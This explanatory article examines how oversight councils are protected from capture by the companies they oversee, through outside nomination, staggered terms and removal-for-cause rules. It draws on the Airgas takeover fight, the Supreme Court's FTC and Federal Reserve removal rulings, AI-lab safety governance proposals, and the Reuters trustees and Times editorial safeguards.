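# Protected oversight councils: outside nomination, staggered terms and limits on removal by a commercial board

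## How a body can be made independent of the company it oversees

A protected council is a board, trust or committee that oversees an organisation, and whose members that organisation cannot freely choose or dismiss. Companies and nonprofits set up these councils to protect a purpose that the pursuit of profit might weaken. Newspaper publishers have used them to shield editors from proprietors. They also exist in companies owned by charitable foundations, in world football, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and at several developers of artificial intelligence. The commercial board is the directors or parent company responsible for the business and its profits. A guardian is a council member who may put the mission ahead of investors' wishes.

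A council matters only if it can sometimes stop a decision that would make money, such as a sale, a product launch or the sacking of an awkward editor. The weakness of the arrangement is that the people it overrules are often the ones who wrote its rules, pay its bills and appoint its members. If they can also replace the council, they can get their way without persuading it.

The threat of removal works even if nobody carries it out. According to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Institutional Arrangements*, a reference text on public regulation, a regulator whom politicians can remove at will has an incentive to serve their short-term interests. A council member whose seat depends on a chief executive's goodwill has the same incentive to serve the chief executive's. This makes a council's record hard to interpret, because ten years without a dismissal might mean that the protection is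 strong or that the members learned early what not to object to.

Many overseers have no power to stop anyone, so few people would bother to replace them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories "an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". The protections below start to matter once a council has real power, and the more power it has, the more effort other people will put into getting round them.

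### Three devices

The appointment mix is the division of a council's seats among the parties that nominate or appoint its members. At one end, the commercial board fills every seat. At the other, the council is self-perpetuating, meaning its members choose their own successors. In between, founders, employees or an outside nominator may choose candidates for some seats. An outside nominator is a person or institution, independent of the company, that proposes or appoints members. If the outside nominator can only propose names and the commercial board can reject them indefinitely, the board cannot choose its own candidates, but it can keep a seat empty.

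Whoever picks the first members has unusual influence, especially in a self-perpetuating body, where those members pick the next ones. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier recommended in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a special formation committee make the first appointments and the council make later ones, since the company could otherwise steer the council over time. Other proposals leave the choice with the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that a developer appoint a board of independent experts to supervise the AI systems the developer uses in-house. Those experts may well be independent-minded, but the appointment rule does not ensure that their successors will be.

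Staggered terms end at different times, so that only part of the council comes up for replacement at once.

Removal protection limits who may dismiss a member before the term ends, and why. It usually takes the form of removal for cause, which allows dismissal only on stated grounds such as misconduct, and not for disagreement. Schuett and colleagues would ask for both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the council's code of conduct, and would rule out removal over the substance of a member's decisions. The strength of the protection then depends largely on who judges whether the reason exists. If the commercial board does, a vague ground like "loss of confidence" lets it dismiss members almost at will.

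### The legal form decides what the devices are worth

The weakest form is the advisory committee, which the company can create and dissolve on its own. Schuett and colleagues describe a version made up entirely of employees. Its members find information easily because they know the company, but senior management can disband it at will, and it cannot enforce its decisions. A committee of outside advisers has the same weaknesses and lacks the inside knowledge.

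A contractual board is a separate legal entity whose agreement with the company can make its decisions binding. Some companies pay the members through a trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. According to Schuett and colleagues, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is contractual liability. A company can therefore still go ahead with a decision if it expects to earn more from it than a court would make it pay. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to sign such a contract, because it would bind them.

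In the strongest form, a trust or foundation holds shares in the company. It may own most of the company, or only a founders share, a special share that carries control or veto rights but little or no economic value. The council's power then comes from company law. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs companies incorporated in that US state, a charter can entitle one class of shares to elect certain directors, and only holders of that class can vote to remove those directors without cause. If a trust holds that class, other shareholders cannot remove its directors just because they dislike them. This still leaves the question of who appoints the trustees. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025)* counts the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the AI developer Anthropic among the governing bodies that are separate from a board of directors but do similar work.

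If the protected members are company directors, the same statute allows at most three staggered classes. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director with or without cause, but if the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) describes how a Delaware judge struck down a clause at VAALCO Energy that allowed removal only for cause, because the company's board was not staggered.

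Legal structure is one of five design choices that Schuett and colleagues set out for an AI company:

- Responsibilities. The board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's ethics principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers.
- Legal structure, internal or external, with or without committees of its own.
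- Membership: how people join and leave, how many there are (most existing boards had between ten and twenty), what expertise they bring, how many hours they give and whether they receive pay.
- Decision-making, including majorities, quorum (the number of members who must be present for a valid vote), and whether the company has to obey.
- Resources, meaning money, information and access to outside experts.

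The paper warns against treating procedural rules as housekeeping. A high quorum can leave a board unable to act, and a board that can hold an emergency meeting only at the company's request will probably not hold one about the company. The advice is based on reasoning and a handful of boards, most of them new in 2023, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what works. The paper also leaves open who would oversee a powerful ethics board.

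### Ways around the devices

Courts have faced attempts at capture for much longer than corporate councils have. *Court-packing aneb jak obsadit soudy svými lidmi* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2019) sorts the methods into expanding a court, emptying it of sitting judges, and swapping the judges for others. All three have company equivalents, and a commercial board has further options because it also controls the budget and the business.

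- Non-renewal is letting a member's term lapse instead of dismissing the member.
- A new eligibility rule is a condition that a member must meet to serve, such as a term limit or a signed code of conduct, brought in when some sitting members will fail it.
- Added seats enlarge the council, and the newcomers outvote the people already there.
- A rewritten charter cuts the council's powers or abolishes it. A kill switch is a clause, often present from the start, that lets a large majority of shareholders do this.
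- Withheld money or information leaves every member in place and unable to do the job.
- Sale of the business passes the thing the council was guarding to an owner whom the old promises may not bind. A mission lock, a legal arrangement that stops owners from dropping a company's stated purpose, is meant to close this route.

A removal-for-cause clause restricts only dismissals, so it does not prevent other changes that can shift control of a board, some of them routine. In Delaware, the bylaws can set the number of directors and their qualifications. If the charter sets the number, only a charter amendment can change it, which is one reason for drafters to put the number there. The Delaware Code also permits a charter to give some directors more than one vote each, so the majority can change hands even if no seats are added.

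A company can weaken a council by cutting its funding, without changing any of its rules. In a survey of 48 public regulators, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, found that 88% received their budgets one year at a time. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) warns that this raises the risk of undue influence. An overseer with an annual budget has to ask its funder for money every year. Schuett and colleagues prefer funding that comes through an intermediary and several years in advance.

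Information is harder to secure by contract, because the council may not know what it is missing. A company can delay a document or bury the important part in a long one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among outside evaluators of AI models. The developer controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or pays them, and evaluators have reported limited access and very short deadlines. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators "employee-like" privileges, and tensions over publishing the findings soon followed.

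### How much time staggering buys

The protection that staggered terms give can be worked out exactly. Suppose a council has *k* equal classes of members, each serving terms of *T* years, so that one class comes up for renewal every *T*/*k* years. A hostile party wants a compliant majority. It fills every vacancy but cannot dismiss anyone early, and the existing members never change sides. To get more than half the seats it needs

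m = floor(k/2) + 1

renewals, where "floor" means rounding down. It waits somewhere between no time and *T*/*k* years for the first renewal, depending on when in the cycle it turns hostile. The remaining *m* − 1 renewals take (*m* − 1)*T*/*k* years. The total wait therefore lies between (*m* − 1)*T*/*k* and *mT*/*k*.

Suppose a council has nine seats in three classes, with staggered three-year terms. A hostile party that fills every seat as it comes up for renewal would hold three seats after the first renewal and six after the second, so it would need one to two years to get the five seats required for a majority. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) gives the same range for company boards facing an unwelcome bidder, with an average of a year and a half.

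The table varies the example. The averages assume that hostility begins at a random point in the cycle.

| Nine-seat council | Shortest wait (years) | Longest wait (years) | Average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, three-year terms | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All seats together, one-year terms | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All seats together, three-year terms | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| One seat every four months, three-year terms | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
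| Three classes, six-year terms | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Three classes, three-year terms, hostile party fills only three seats | no majority | no majority | no majority |
| Three classes, three-year terms, dismissal at will | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three classes, three-year terms, ten added seats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any odd number of classes, the average wait before a majority of seats has come up for renewal is half the term length, *T*/2, or a year and a half with three-year terms. Only longer terms lengthen it. The shortest wait matters more, because a commercial board can often choose when to start a dispute, and if all the seats expire together it can start one the month before they do. Staggering three-year terms in three classes raises the shortest wait from zero to one year. With an even number of classes, the council is split evenly after half the renewals, and that deadlock may be enough for a hostile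 board's purposes.

In the row where the hostile party fills only three seats, the appointment mix is what keeps the commercial board from gaining control. Even after thirty years, the board's appointees are still two votes short of a majority. But if the council needs seven votes out of nine to act, those three members can block any action.

If a hostile party can dismiss members at will and fill the vacancies, it can take control of the council almost immediately instead of waiting for terms to expire. If it can dismiss but not appoint, it can still remove enough members to leave the council without a quorum. It could also take control by adding ten seats and filling them with its own appointees. The nine original members would keep their places and their protection against dismissal, but the new members could outvote them ten to nine.

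Staggered terms can protect a board by delaying a change of control. Bebchuk and colleagues looked at hostile takeover bids in the United States from 1996 to 2000 and found no bidder that had won control through shareholder votes against what they call an effective staggered board, one that a bidder cannot get round by removing directors or adding seats. The case of the medical-device maker Circon helps explain why. U.S. Surgical bid for the company in 1996 and won two board seats in October 1997, but agreed to its own sale to another company before the next election and dropped the bid. A Circon director had advised holding out: "we fight until the last minute, last day, last hour, and something will happen".

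Evidence about staggered boards in takeovers applies poorly to protected councils. A bidder has to stay interested and keep its financing in place for a year or more, and must persuade shareholders in two elections. A parent company that already owns the business and appoints the council has nobody to persuade and can wait for members' terms to expire. A year's delay may bring press attention, a lawsuit or a change of chief executive. Any of these might save the council, but the council cannot count on them.

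Staggered terms only delay a hostile party that also controls nominations. Once an outside nominator fills the seats, vacancies no longer help the commercial board, which has to find another route, such as rewriting the charter or selling the company. Staggered terms then protect the council from its nominator. If the university or foundation that proposes members falls under the company's influence, replacing a majority of a nine-seat council still takes between one and two years, which gives others time to notice.

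## Staggered terms and removal for cause in court: Airgas and the US agencies

Calculations based on staggered terms hold only if every term runs its full length. In 2010 a company trying to buy Airgas, an American distributor of industrial gases, found a way to cut the terms short, and the Delaware courts had to decide whether this was legal.

Shareholders of a Delaware company with a staggered board elect one class of directors at each annual meeting, and by default they can remove directors mid-term only for cause. The stagger depends on this removal rule, because if a majority could dismiss directors at will, a bidder with majority support could remove the whole board in a single vote.

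A poison pill lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if any shareholder's stake passes a set threshold. This dilutes the bidder's stake and makes the purchase prohibitively expensive. The directors can withdraw the pill, so a hostile bidder must either persuade them or replace them. Airgas had set its threshold at 15%, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. Its nine directors were divided into three classes, and its charter departed from the Delaware default by letting holders of 67% of the voting power remove a director without cause. Changing the staggered-board rules also required 67%.

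### The bid for Airgas

Air Products, a competitor, offered Airgas shareholders $60 a share in February 2010 and had raised this to $65.50 by September, valuing the company at $5.5 billion. The Airgas board called each offer "grossly inadequate". The shares traded above the offer price throughout, though a share price during a takeover fight partly reflects investors' hopes of a better bid.

Airgas's shareholders then elected Air Products' three candidates at the annual meeting on 15 September, and Airgas's chief executive, Peter McCausland, lost his seat. They also passed a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to 18 January 2011. Since going public in 1986, Airgas had never held its annual meeting earlier in the year than 28 July. Under the bylaw, three more directors would face election after four months instead of a year, and Air Products could have filled six of nine seats within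 a year of its first offer.

Eight days after the meeting, the Airgas board added a tenth seat and gave it to McCausland, whom the shareholders had just voted out. This did not block Air Products, because six seats out of ten would still have been a majority, but it shows that incumbents can add seats as easily as attackers can.

Airgas sued over the bylaw and initially lost. Its charter provided that a director's term expired at the annual meeting "in the third year following the year of their election". Chancellor Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery read this literally. Directors elected in 2008 could leave in January 2011, because January is part of 2011 and "annual" means once a year. He resolved the ambiguity in favour of shareholders' voting rights, and noted that Airgas could have written "three-year terms" or set a minimum gap between meetings.

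The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him on 23 November. Justice Ridgely (2010), in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products & Chemicals, Inc.*, agreed that the wording was ambiguous but looked at how companies understood it. Among the Fortune 500, 58 Delaware companies with staggered boards used similar wording, and 46 of them, including Air Products, told their shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Directors who left in January 2011 would have served 28 months, which the court did not accept as approximately three years.

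The court then treated the shortened term as a removal. It relied on *Essential Enterprises*, a 1960 Delaware case that struck down a bylaw letting a majority of shareholders dismiss staggered directors before their terms ended. Air Products argued that its bylaw only set the date of a meeting. Ridgely answered that in substance the bylaw put three directors out of office eight months early, and called this a "de facto removal". Removal without cause required 67% of all the voting power. The bylaw had won 51.8% of the votes cast, or 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote.

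Airgas won, but only after a trial and an appeal over a phrase that its drafters could have made clear. The rules of a protected council could have the same problem. If a member's term ends "at the annual meeting" and the commercial board sets the date of that meeting, the board can shorten the term. Ending the term on a calendar date prevents this.

Air Products also could not control its own nominees. By late October the three directors it had put on the Airgas board were voting with the others to reject its bid. In December they joined the rest of the board in rejecting a final offer of $70 a share, when the whole board thought Airgas was worth at least $78 a share. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to whoever nominated them. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let the board keep its poison pill, and Air Products dropped its bid.

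The formula for how long a hostile party needs to capture a council assumes obedient appointees, so it may understate the delay. But Air Products had to find candidates other shareholders would vote for, while a parent company that fills council seats by itself can choose people it expects to agree with it.

### Does a staggered board do any good?

Bebchuk and colleagues, who found no ballot-box victory over an effective staggered board in takeover data from 1996 to 2000, also found that such boards worked as a defence. Targets with one stayed independent in 61% of cases, against 34% for other targets, and the first bidder succeeded in 14% of cases, against 34%. The remaining targets were sold to a different buyer.

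Researchers disagree about whether staggered boards benefit shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that effective staggered boards cut the returns of shareholders in hostile-bid targets by 8 to 10%, because higher premiums in completed deals did not make up for the deals that fell through. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Bebchuk and Cohen studied public companies generally, not only takeover targets, and found that those with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The link was stronger for boards staggered under the charter, which shareholders cannot amend on their own, than for boards staggered under bylaws that shareholders can amend.

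It is hard to tell cause from effect in a comparison of this kind, since managers of struggling companies have more reason to want protection. Cremers, Litov and Sepe, in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), followed companies from 1978 to 2011 to see how their value changed when they adopted or dropped a staggered board. They found no evidence that these changes hurt value. In companies that depended on innovation, or on long relationships with employees, customers and suppliers, staggered boards were associated with higher value. They argue that a staggered board makes a company's promises more credible, because a takeover is less likely to break them.

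The Airgas rulings gave researchers a way to test how staggered boards affect company value. For about six weeks in 2010, between Chandler's decision and Ridgely's, staggered boards in Delaware were weaker than investors had thought. Ridgely's decision made them strong again. Cohen and Wang, in *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (2013), compared the share prices of companies more and less exposed to the rulings around the two dates and concluded that investors saw staggered boards as reducing value. Amihud and Stoyanov, in *Do Staggered Boards Harm Shareholders?* (2017), reran the analysis and found that the result lost statistical significance under other specifications. Cohen and Wang replied that it survived a wide range of checks. The two rulings provide only two short periods of price movements to study, so it is not surprising that the results depend a good deal on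 the choice of sample.

Massachusetts offers the cleaner experiment because most of the companies studied there did not choose staggered boards themselves, which largely removes the worry that weak managers choose them. In 1990, while the British conglomerate BTR was trying to take over the Norton Company of Worcester, the state required companies incorporated there to have staggered boards. Daines, Li and Wang, in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2021), found that Tobin's Q rose on average at the affected companies. The gains came mainly from companies early in their life, whose investors know much less than managers do about the business, and the companies invested more in research and obtained more patents. A result from one state's law may not apply to large, mature corporations, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that staggered boards always do harm.

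The research on firm value is even less useful for judging a mission council than the takeover results are. Tobin's Q reflects what investors will pay for a company, so a council that does its job by blocking a profitable but dangerous product may lower it, while a company whose council never blocks anything could have a high Q. None of these studies measures whether a company kept to a stated purpose, and all of them concern directors whom shareholders elect. The innovation findings are the most relevant, since an AI developer also asks people to trust promises about the distant future, but Cremers and colleagues' evidence concerns promises that eventually benefit shareholders financially.

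### Long terms at the Federal Reserve

Public agencies are a closer match, because lawmakers staggered their members' terms to distance them from the President who appoints them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, and a President relying on expiring terms needs four vacancies to appoint a majority.

| Body | Seats | Term (years) | Gap between renewals (years) | Wait for a majority (years) |
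|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airgas board before the tenth seat | 9, in three classes | 3 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Federal Trade Commission, if evenly spaced | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Federal Reserve governors | 7 | 14 | 2 | 6 to 8 |

If governors leave only when their terms expire, a President gets two appointments in one four-year term and needs most of a second term to reach four. In practice, vacancies come faster because governors resign. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, then received a full term running to 2038. The Senate also has to confirm each nominee, and the governors share decisions on interest rates with representatives of the regional Federal Reserve banks. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget, so Congress cannot use annual funding to put pressure on it.

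All of this depends on the President being unable to dismiss governors early. The Supreme Court notes in a footnote to *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that, without some protection from removal, the expiry date that a statute sets for a term is only "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

### The Federal Trade Commission loses its protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. Five commissioners run it, and the statute allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, and the decision stood for 91 years.

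President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the listed causes. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for unpaid salary. Nine years before *Humphrey's*, the Court had held in *Myers v. United States* that a President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the President must control those who carry out the laws. In *Humphrey's* the justices unanimously distinguished the FTC. They saw its work as closer to that of a court or legislature than to that of the executive, so Congress could protect its members. The ruling came too late to return Humphrey to his seat, but his estate won the unpaid salary.

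In January 2025 the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican commissioners. The chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as former chairs customarily do, so President Donald Trump could fill her seat and gain a Republican majority without firing anyone. In March he nevertheless fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim that either had done anything the statute lists as grounds for removal. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts the rule that no more than three commissioners may come from one party, which is why the commission had minority members. The firings removed the commissioners most likely to object, although they could not have outvoted a full Republican majority.

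A district court ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. In her 2025 dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Justice Elena Kagan objected that the majority was handing the President control of independent agencies "stay order by stay order" before it had ruled on the law. A member who wins a lawsuit after years out of office may find that the decisions she wanted to influence were made long ago.

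On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution grants executive power to a single President, so officials who exercise that power on the President's behalf must answer to him, and they can do so only if he may dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules and collects civil penalties in the billions of dollars, which the majority counted as executive work. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's*.

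Slaughter argued that Congress had built many agencies in reliance on the 1935 decision and should be free to set reasonable limits on dismissal. The majority replied that such a test would also let Congress take over the Departments of Commerce and Education, most of the Department of Justice and other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as now precarious.

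Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that the ruling gave the President control of the agencies but left in place the very broad powers Congress had given them. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026), which is hostile to the decision, treats his concurrence as the clearest account of the ruling's practical effects. Similarly, if a chief executive gains control of a company council that can veto product releases, the chief executive then holds that veto and can present the council's approvals as independent.

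### The Federal Reserve keeps its own

On the same day, by five votes to four, the Court left Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing-finance regulator had accused her of mortgage fraud over loans she took out before joining the Federal Reserve. The President called for her resignation on social media, and five days later he sent her a letter of dismissal that cited the allegation as cause. No President had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

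Here the President had given a reason, so the dispute was about who decides whether a reason is good enough. The government argued that the President alone does. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that courts can review the decision, since otherwise the words "for cause" would be no restraint. The government also argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was sufficient cause, while Cook argued that only misconduct in office or ineligibility for it was. The Court rejected both definitions. It set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and it asked whether the charge really implies unfitness or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts reasoned that governors would otherwise know that any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and that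 this would influence their votes.

The Court ruled on the narrower ground that Cook's fixed term and protection from removal together entitled her to notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer before dismissal. A written exchange would have met this requirement, but a social-media post telling her to resign did not.

The Court also rejected the argument that a wrongly dismissed governor can only wait and perhaps collect back pay, which was all Humphrey's estate could seek. A judge may keep a governor in her seat while the case proceeds.

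The protection has limits. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and they left the President free to try again to remove her with proper notice. Congress could still repeal the for-cause clause. The majority tied the protection to monetary policy and declined to suggest that it would cover unrelated regulatory powers if Congress added them. Four justices dissented, and one of them, Clarence Thomas, would have held the clause unconstitutional.

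Cook kept her seat and Slaughter did not because of how the majority read the Constitution, and in particular the history of American central banking since the 1780s. The wording of the statutes does not explain the difference, since the FTC's clause was the more specific of the two and the President had not tried to satisfy it. A well-drafted removal clause can still fail if a higher rule overrides it, as Air Products' bylaw did because Airgas's charter outranked it.

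### Copying the agencies inside an AI lab

Before either ruling, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed similar protections for safety staff at AI companies. The article, published in Lawfare, used OpenAI as its main example.

OpenAI then had a Preparedness Team, which tested new models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case on to management and the board. Management chose what to do, and on paper the board could overrule it.

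Caputo objected to the role of the advisory group, which sat between the team and the board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect members from dismissal. If the team thought a model dangerous and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board would then have to check the chief executive using information that had passed through people the chief executive had picked. Under the staggering formula, a one-year rotation means that a chief executive who wanted a friendlier group would wait at most twelve months.

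The proposal would protect members of both bodies from removal and require the board to ratify appointments instead of merely giving its opinion. A fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for the work, much as the Federal Reserve covers its expenses with interest from the securities it holds. The safety bodies would report directly to the board or a similar body. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from other work, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

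There is a good argument that insulation makes more sense in a company than in a government. Much of the case against independent agencies is that a President can claim to have been elected to set priorities, whereas a chief executive has no such mandate from the people a dangerous model might harm. *Slaughter* concerns the President's constitutional powers, so it does not apply to private companies.

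A council's protection depends on who can change its rules. Roberts wrote in *Cook* that any change to the Federal Reserve's scheme "must come from Congress", so a President who dislikes the for-cause clause has to get a repeal through both houses. The rules of OpenAI's advisory group were in a company policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite. If management drafts the new version and the board approves it, the protection lasts only as long as the board wants it to. OpenAI's board, which would have ratified the appointments, had lost most of its own members within days of dismissing the chief executive in November 2023.

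A lab could put the protections in its charter, which in Delaware the directors and shareholders must both vote to amend. That is better than a policy document, but it does little if the same people control both votes. The closest equivalent to Congress would be an outside party with a separate vote on any change, such as a trust that holds its own class of shares. Caputo recognizes that safety teams need a body above them that can stand up to the chief executive, and mentions Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, as one possible form. But once a lab has such a body, that body provides most of the protection, and the removal clauses for staff are a useful addition.

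Protection from removal is also harder to enforce in a company. Cook could ask a federal court to keep her in her post because a statute gave her the post. A safety researcher dismissed in breach of company policy would more likely have an employment claim, which could win them some money. To give the researcher protection closer to Cook's, the company would have to agree in advance that a dismissal takes effect only after notice, a reply and a decision by an outside arbitrator, and that the researcher keeps the post and access to the models until then. A company might well resist allowing continued access, since that would leave its most sensitive systems open to someone it had accused of misconduct.

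The separate fund may be the easiest part of Caputo's proposal to protect if the company later changes its mind. A company can cancel next year's budget or rewrite a policy, but it cannot easily recover money it has already given to an independent trustee. The fund would pay for salaries and outside experts, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model, which the company would still control.

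## Trustees and editorial committees at Reuters, The Times and The Wall Street Journal

Editors need protection because their jobs depend on owners, who may want kinder coverage of a political ally or of their other businesses. At the news agency Reuters, trustees hold a special share that can outvote a hostile buyer. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London in 1981 and The Wall Street Journal in 2007, he instead promised that outsiders could veto an editor's dismissal. At both papers the editor left within about fourteen months of the purchase, and the outsiders never got to use their veto.

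### The share at Reuters

In 1941 the Press Association, which owned Reuters, wanted to sell half the shares to newspaper proprietors. Because wartime censorship and propaganda threatened news agencies everywhere, the shareholders agreed that no single interest, group or faction should dominate Reuters, and that it should keep its integrity, independence and freedom from bias. These commitments became the Trust Principles. When Reuters went public in 1984, anyone with enough money could have bought control, so the owners created the Reuters Founders Share Company to hold one special share.

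Nobody can buy the Reuters Founders Share Company itself. Under its *Memorandum of Association*, it is a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has members instead of shareholders. The trustees are both its members and its directors.

Originally the trustees guarded a 15% limit on any single shareholding. Shareholders who exceeded it would lose the votes on their stake until the Reuters board had sold the excess. In a booklet about its history, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), as it is now called, writes that the trustees defeated attacks on Reuters's independence by refusing to relax the limit. The booklet names no attackers, so it is hard to judge how serious the attacks were.

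Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules. The trustees' Founders Share gains votes if anyone they have not approved acquires 15% or more of the voting shares, or tries to control 30% or more. The trustees can then generally cast enough votes, alone or with approved shareholders, to cancel out the buyer's votes or form a majority, even if the buyer owns most of the shares. Thomson Reuters also needs the trustees' written consent to change the rights attached to the Founders Share, to sell Reuters to an outsider, or to make material acquisitions or disposals in the news business.

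Trustees serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The rules allow 14 to 18 of them, and there are currently 15. A nomination committee proposes candidates, and the board of trustees appoints them. Its members are:

- the trustees' chairman and deputy chairman, and three more people whom the chairman picks;
- two people chosen in consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, who have historically been judges of that court;
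- representatives of press associations from Britain and Australia;
- one representative of the Thomson Reuters board, which had two in 2018.

Judges are an unusual but good choice of outside nominator, because they have no commercial stake in Reuters and the company has little to offer them. However, they hold only two places on the committee that recommends new trustees. The trustees still largely choose their own successors, and outsiders check their choices.

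The terms are also less staggered than they appear. A trustee's term ends on the 31 December after the third anniversary of appointment. Six of the present trustees joined in 2024 and two in 2021, so if all eight serve ordinary terms, their seats, a majority of the fifteen, come up for renewal on 31 December 2027. If the commercial board filled the seats, it could wait for that date to replace a majority of the trustees. It does not, so the main risk is a loss of experience.

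### How Thomson got past the 15% limit

In May 2007 the Thomson Corporation, a Canadian information company, proposed to buy Reuters for about $17 billion. The Thomson family controlled the corporation through an investment company, Woodbridge, which would own about 53% of the combined business.

Because of the founders share, Thomson and Reuters needed the trustees' support to combine. In their joint statement of 8 May, *Thomson and Reuters in discussions to form global leader* (Thomson Reuters, 2007), the two boards called that support "a non-waivable pre-condition". One week later the trustees gave their support and exempted Woodbridge from the ownership limit.

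Unions at Reuters had written to the trustees to object. If the trustees would breach the limit for the Thomson family, they asked, "why should anyone in the future pay attention to the remaining trust principles?" Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism* (2007), which reprints a press report from the time, also reports that staff were upset by the speed of the decision. In Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007), a union official called the safeguards "worthless".

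The trustees could answer that the principles themselves conflicted. The last one requires every effort to expand Reuters and maintain its leading position, and the trustees had concluded that the sale would help secure its finances. But the rule against control by one interest makes no exception for owners with a good reputation. The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said, "The future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles," according to a Financial Times report repeated in *The Trust Principles*, a page on The Baron, a website for Reuters veterans. His view of what was good for Reuters is defensible, but it is odd for the chairman of a body whose purpose was to uphold the principles.

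In return, the trustees received mostly contractual protections. Woodbridge promised to support the Trust Principles, to vote its shares accordingly, and to get the trustees' consent before transferring them to anyone who had not made the same promise. If Woodbridge's stake falls to 35% or below, the founders share regains its old rights. Thomson Reuters described these protections to investors as "even more precise" than the earlier ones.

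The Reuters protections may be more precise, but they are weaker against the Thomson family. The trustees have irrevocably approved Woodbridge as a shareholder for as long as the family controls it, so its stake does not trigger the Founders Share's special votes. The trustees review how Woodbridge intends to vote on each shareholder resolution and can invoke their agreement with it if they object. Woodbridge owned about 70% of Thomson Reuters in March 2026, so no outsider can take control unless the family sells.

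Later bargains went better for the trustees. In 2009 Thomson Reuters gave up its London listing and planned to cancel the founders share in its British parent company. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) reported worries that the trustees would lose their power, but the trustees kept their share in the Canadian parent. In 2018 they supported the sale of a majority stake in the company's financial-data business to funds managed by Blackstone, a private equity firm. In exchange they gained the power to block a sale of Reuters itself and a commitment to keep it as a separate unit. The data business also signed a 30-year contract to pay for Reuters news. Under a 2020 agreement, Reuters must invest all the licence fees from that contract, now with the London Stock Exchange Group, in its own business.

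The most recent changes are to the trustees' membership. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in January that Stephen Toope, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, would succeed Kim Williams as chairman. Emma Cowdroy, who runs the news agency Australian Associated Press, became a trustee in October 2025.

### The Times: an editor resigns before anyone can dismiss him

The Thomson family also owned The Times and The Sunday Times until it sold them to Murdoch in 1981. British law required a minister's consent for a newspaper purchase of this size, normally after an inquiry by the competition authority. The trade secretary, John Biffen, skipped the inquiry because the papers were losing money and might otherwise have closed. He attached conditions to his consent, and breaking them would have been a criminal offence.

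Murdoch agreed to leave editorial opinion and the direction of journalists to the editors, and agreed that the company could not appoint or dismiss either editor without the approval of most of the independent national directors. These directors were outsiders on the board of the papers' holding company, and those already serving had to approve any new ones. They could also rule on disputes between an editor and the owner.

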